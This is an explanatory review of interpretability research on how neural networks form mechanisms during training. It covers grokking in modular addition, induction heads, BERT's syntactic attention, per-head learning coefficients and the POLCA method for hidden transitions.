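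A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the networks can only use approximate groups. A neuron with frequency 14 responds almost equally to numbers that are 8 apart. If it responds strongly to the right answer c, it also responds strongly to c + 8 and c − 8, and a little less to c + 16 and c − 16. Neurons with another frequency respond to a different group around c, so c is the strongest candidate overall.

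McCracken and colleagues use this picture to calculate how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by 0.1 per frequency. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. This fits the small number of key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which the algorithm alone didn't explain. McCracken and colleagues found that the number grows logarithmically with the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They don't know why networks with a trainable embedding table use only a few frequencies when simpler ones use them all.

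They also describe the neurons differently. In the first layer, most neurons receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products, whereas Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' activity using products. Both descriptions can be right, because a neuron creates products when it replaces negative sums with zero. It is still an open question how much of the multiplication happens before that, in attention.

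Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that attention contributes very little to the computation, and that the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues describe it doesn't arise in practice. If a neuron's waves in a and b have the same phase, its input depends only on the sum of the two positions on the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm starts. In a comparison of 703 trained models, neurons in transformers with ordinary and with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock showed the pizza pattern in its neurons' inputs.

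The outputs may still differ in degree. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the scores for right answers depend on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means no dependence. Their pizza network got 0.17 and their clock network got 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some dependence on a − b in both. A network could begin its computation as a pizza network does and remove most of that dependence before its output, which would also fit the 95% in Nanda and colleagues' main run.

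### Do the three phases survive?

For the main run, restricted and excluded loss work whether attention or the neurons did the multiplying, because both measures filter the logits. Discarding terms to compute restricted loss lowered the loss in Nanda and colleagues' finished network, so that network didn't need them. Discarding them would be a problem in a network that did, such as Furuta and colleagues' subtraction network.

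Other networks may go through different stages. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also divides grokking into three stages, but one is memorisation and two are generalisation. In its two-layer network, test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. During that stage, each neuron's leading frequency strengthened as weight decay removed the others, so circuit formation and cleanup happened together. Weight decay became the main force only after about step 10,000, when it slowly raised test accuracy towards 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation, and the sharp drop in test loss came later.

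The two-layer network also memorised in an orderly way. It first learned the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and it learned those only afterwards. All the frequencies in a neuron grew during this stage, but at different rates. The paper describes this as a "perturbed Fourier solution" that overfits the training data.

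Interpreting excluded loss depends on the assumption that memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies. If a network memorises partly by strengthening the frequencies it will later use to generalise, removing them to compute excluded loss will also damage its memorised answers. Excluded loss could then rise before the network had learned anything that worked on unseen questions. Nanda and colleagues' main run shows no sign of this problem, since excluded loss fell during memorisation.

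## Has a detected transition led to an unknown mechanism in any other network?

In one small language model, a measure computed on successive checkpoints led researchers to a previously undescribed circuit, although they already had a hunch about what to look for. In the other well-studied cases, researchers either knew the structure before they linked it to a transition, or used the transition to find out what a network had learned without working out the mechanism.

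Most of these cases involve networks that learn from ordinary text. When a language model suddenly improves, researchers can look at which words it now predicts better for clues to what changed. Modular addition offers fewer clues because the newly correct sums look much alike.

### Induction heads

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An induction head is an attention head that helps by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the score of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

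The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. The later head, called the induction head, attends to the position after an earlier "Mrs" and raises the score of the token there, "Dursley". A model with one layer can't do this, because the later head uses the output of the earlier one.

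Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected this circuit to a sudden change early in training. They examined 34 transformers and found that, in those with more than one layer, the loss briefly fell faster than it had just before, making a small bump in a loss curve that otherwise only flattens.

They also tracked an in-context learning score, which measures how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Later tokens should be easier to predict if the model makes good use of earlier text. The difference rose from below 0.15 before the bump to about 0.4 after it, which means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the later position, up from less than 1.2 times. Most of this improvement came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when induction heads also formed.

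The circuit was published before the bump. Olsson and colleagues write that they discovered induction heads in their previous paper, where they worked out from the weights of a two-layer model how one works. They already had a test for detecting others.

The order in which the researchers noticed things before publishing is less clear. The paper's contribution statement credits Chris Olah with first discovering the "induction bump" in a two-layer model. He then thought to check which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and connected it to in-context learning. It is unclear from the statement whether he already knew about induction heads when he saw the bump. The bump led to a discovery about what the model could do, but there is no evidence that it led to the discovery of the circuit.

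The transition that Olsson and colleagues studied might have led to the circuit if nobody had already known about it. They compared a model's predictions before and after the transition on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, and most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

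Someone who had never heard of induction heads could have inferred from this that the model had started copying from earlier in the text. One-layer models show no bump, which would have suggested that the copying takes two steps. That is much more than anyone could learn from the accuracy curve of a network learning modular addition. They would still have had to find the heads and work out how they match tokens.

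Knowing the circuit also made a better experiment possible. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key k at position j with the key just before it:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1),

where the network learns a value of s between 0 and 1. This gives a single head the information that normally has to come from an earlier one. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it sooner. Nobody could have designed this test without knowing that the circuit depends on looking one token back.

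The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each one. They also warn that the bump may occur when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. If so, several kinds of circuit would form together, and induction heads would be the kind that researchers knew how to recognise.

Their measurements turned up one component they couldn't explain, an unusual head that developed in a six-layer model during the second half of training. It wasn't an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the earlier change.

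Nanda was a core contributor to this paper, and Lieberum supplied a replication in which he looked for induction heads in fully trained public models. Five months before they published their analysis of grokking, Nanda had already studied a transition that researchers could match to a circuit, and Lieberum had studied that circuit.

Later theory on induction heads also started with a known mechanism and then studied when it emerges. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed how a simplified transformer learns the circuit. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head's emergence. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling a long text roughly quadruples that time.

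### A sudden change without a sudden cause

Finding when a transition happened doesn't necessarily narrow down which parts of the network caused it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes transformers trained on a simpler copying task. The network receives a sequence such as A 0 B 1 A and must output the label that followed A earlier, which is 0. After a sudden drop in the loss, accuracy reached 99.99%.

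The paper measures a head's "induction strength" as its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one, and reports that induction heads emerged at the same time as the drop. But according to Barez and colleagues' summary of these experiments, many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and the sharp change came from their combined contributions.

Suppose, for example, that ten heads each add h points to the right label's lead over the wrong one, where h grows steadily from 0 to 0.8, and that the rest of the network subtracts 4 points. The lead is then 10h − 4.

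| Contribution of each head (h) | Lead of the right label | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 98% |

The answer switches from wrong to right when h passes 0.4, but nothing special happens to any head at that moment. Removing heads one at a time from the finished network wouldn't reveal much, since losing one of the ten only lowers the probability from 98% to 96%. The analyst would have to remove several at once, and would need some idea of which ones belong together.

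### Syntactic attention structure

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads focus on grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and the noun it describes. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

Other researchers had found such heads in finished models by 2019, so Chen and colleagues didn't discover the structure by watching training. They took their method of measuring the heads from that earlier work. It uses each head's attention to predict which words in a sentence are connected, then compares the predictions with a grammatical analysis.

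To date the changes, they looked for the sharpest bend in each curve f. This is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score goes from 50 to 52 and then to 65 over two equal intervals, the value at the middle point is 13 − 2 = 11. The formula always picks some point, even on a gentle curve, so one still has to check that the bend is sharp.

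In all three ordinary runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply. The model began to improve quickly on BLiMP only afterwards. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. As in modular addition, an internal structure formed before the ability it seems to support.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatically connected words. The results after 100,000 steps were:

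| Attention to connected words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Penalising the structure throughout training held back grammatical ability, which suggests that the model needs the structure. But the penalty would also have disrupted any other method that relies on attending to the same words, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how the model uses them. Rewarding the structure raised the loss and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged.

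The penalised runs also showed a sharp bend in the loss curve at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, even though the attention structure wasn't forming. Chen and colleagues had not defined this bend in advance. They inferred that the model was learning an alternative strategy and tried to work out what it was.

The researchers tested how well the model guessed a hidden word when it could see passages of different lengths. Its guesses improved first with the longest passages, then with shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was. They concluded that the model was using the broader meaning of a passage instead of local grammar.

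Here a detected transition led researchers to a previously unknown strategy, but not to the mechanism behind it. They didn't identify the heads or neurons that carry out the strategy, or what these compute. They also cautioned that attention doesn't reliably show which words matter to a model's answer.

### The multigram circuit

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) contains the best example of a measure leading researchers to a circuit. They studied two-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLPs.

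They started from five training stages that Hoogland and colleagues had identified in the same networks. The networks first learn which tokens tend to follow which, then learn longer common sequences. Next they develop heads that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, and finally they converge. Changes in the LLC, the estimate of a network's effective complexity, coincide with such stages. But researchers named the stages after abilities and heads they already knew how to measure, so identifying the stages didn't by itself reveal a new mechanism.

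Wang and colleagues made the LLC more specific by estimating it for one attention head at a time, letting only that head's weights vary, and by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of text. The per-head estimates separated heads by type. Heads with similar curves over training had similar functions. Those with lower values tended to follow simple rules, while those with higher values memorised more.

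Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it specialised in patterns common in code. They removed each head in turn and looked at the examples where the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, the examples for the head with the higher LLC on code contained more punctuation and special characters. The refined LLC had revealed a difference in function between two heads of a known type.

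The new circuit deals with multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with other tokens in between, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket. A single head can learn simple multigrams, but Wang and colleagues suspected that harder ones require heads in both layers to work together. They expected this to begin around the third stage, because until then a two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer network. They also expected it to displace some of the simple multigrams the heads had learned earlier.

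To test this, Wang and colleagues generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can produce only the simpler patterns, and estimated each head's LLC on it. From about the third stage, these LLCs fell relative to those on ordinary text. To their surprise, the fall was especially large in some first-layer heads that seemed to work on multigrams throughout training. They therefore proposed that these heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams themselves and had begun to supply information to the second layer.

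They checked the idea in three ways:

- **Removing heads.** At the end of training, removing a certain first-layer head damaged bracket matching, as did removing a certain second-layer head. At step 8,500, the first-layer head had been responsible for different patterns.
- **Blocking the connection.** They replaced what the second-layer head receives from the first-layer multigram heads with an average value. On nested brackets, the loss rose from about the time they had predicted. On simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.
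- **Comparing weights.** In the fourth stage, the second-layer multigram heads increasingly drew on the output of the first-layer ones to decide where to attend.

The LLC therefore did more than confirm a circuit that researchers had already described. It led them to examine particular heads during a particular period, and the surprising result made them change their hypothesis. But the researchers themselves came up with the idea of cooperation between layers and chose the artificial text to test it. They then used other tools to establish the connection.

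The result is also less complete than the account of modular addition. Wang and colleagues show which heads work together and on what kind of text, but they don't give a step-by-step algorithm for matching nested brackets. An analyst with only the finished network might also have found the connection between the heads, since removing either one from that network damaged the same patterns. The training history made it easier to see that the first-layer head had changed function.

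Wang and colleagues can't guarantee their LLC estimates are accurate, because the true values for transformers are unknown, but they have reason to believe the estimates put the heads in the right order. Barez and colleagues add that the refined estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have so far used them only on toy models.

### Finding skills without naming them first

Most of the changes described so far were large enough to notice, or involved a structure that researchers had chosen to track. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for sudden changes that don't show up in the overall loss. Their method, POLCA, groups examples that a network learns at the same time and in the same way.

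It first splits the loss by example, then splits each example's loss by direction in the space of weights. For a given example and direction, the change in loss is approximately

slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction,

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose that in one direction the slope is −0.5 and the weights move by 0.2, which lowers the loss by 0.10. In another direction the slope is 0.3 and the weights move by 0.3, which raises it by 0.09. The example's loss falls by only 0.01, so its ordinary learning curve hides two much larger changes.

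At successive checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the directions in which the loss is most sharply curved. For each direction, they group examples whose loss curves have similar shapes.

They tested this on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry. In 147 + 238, for example, the 7 and 8 make 15, so the tens column needs an extra 1. The table shows how well different versions of the method isolated the digits that need a carry, and how many groups changed suddenly after the overall loss levelled off.

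| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA found carrying without labels marking which digits involved it. The comparison with the first two rows somewhat favors POLCA, because it makes separate groups for each direction and so has more chances to produce one made up almost entirely of carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues also knew in advance that carrying was a skill worth checking for.

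They had no such list for English. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions in which the average loss fell. In 22 of them, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model should predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained phrases that rename a noun, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France".

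POLCA can therefore use hidden transitions to suggest skills that nobody specified beforehand, but it doesn't explain how the network performs them. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope the directions will help locate the mechanisms, but a direction can involve weights from all over a network, and they acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts. To explain carrying, an analyst would still have to find where the network stores the extra 1 and how it adds it.

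The method also needs frequent checkpoints. In the arithmetic experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps, which may not be feasible for large models.

### Choosing what to interpret

One practical argument for following a network through training is that an analyst can't study every part of a large model in detail. Olsson and colleagues' largest model, for example, has 1,600 attention heads. Barez and colleagues argue that once a researcher knows when a change happened, the parts that changed at that time become candidates for the mechanism. An analyst could start with those parts rather than the whole network.

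There is also a scientific case for studying training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most research on circuits examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Such research can show what the model computes but not why it came to compute it that way. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how mechanisms form during training, hope to act on such explanations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying finished models to an autopsy and argues that monitoring training could let developers prevent unsafe behaviour from forming.

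Chen and colleagues showed on a small scale that a penalty can stop a structure from developing, but they could design the penalty only because they knew which structure to penalise. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system combines monitoring, intervention and follow-up checks at scale. The evidence from LLC curves is also largely retrospective.

A shortlist based on timing may also be wrong. If many heads improve gradually, the ones that change most during the transition may not be the ones that matter most, and some important changes may have happened much earlier. Other parts of the network may change at the same time for unrelated reasons.

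Even a correct shortlist can become outdated as training continues. Barez and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm stayed the same while the components implementing it changed, and other research in which induction heads later acquired a new role. An explanation that is correct for a checkpoint at the transition may therefore be wrong for the finished network, which is the one people use.

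Detected stages are more useful for choosing which checkpoints to compare. An analyst could take one checkpoint from before a transition and one from after it, and see which examples the network handles differently. In Olsson and colleagues' models, those examples were repeated text, which strongly suggests copying. The analyst could then look for a mechanism that would produce that change, and test groups of components in case no single one has much effect.

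Examining the earlier checkpoint reveals more in some networks than in others. In modular addition, the waves are clearest at the end of training, after the network has lost most of its memorised answers. Wang and colleagues could see that the first-layer head in their network had changed function only because they had also examined it at step 8,500.
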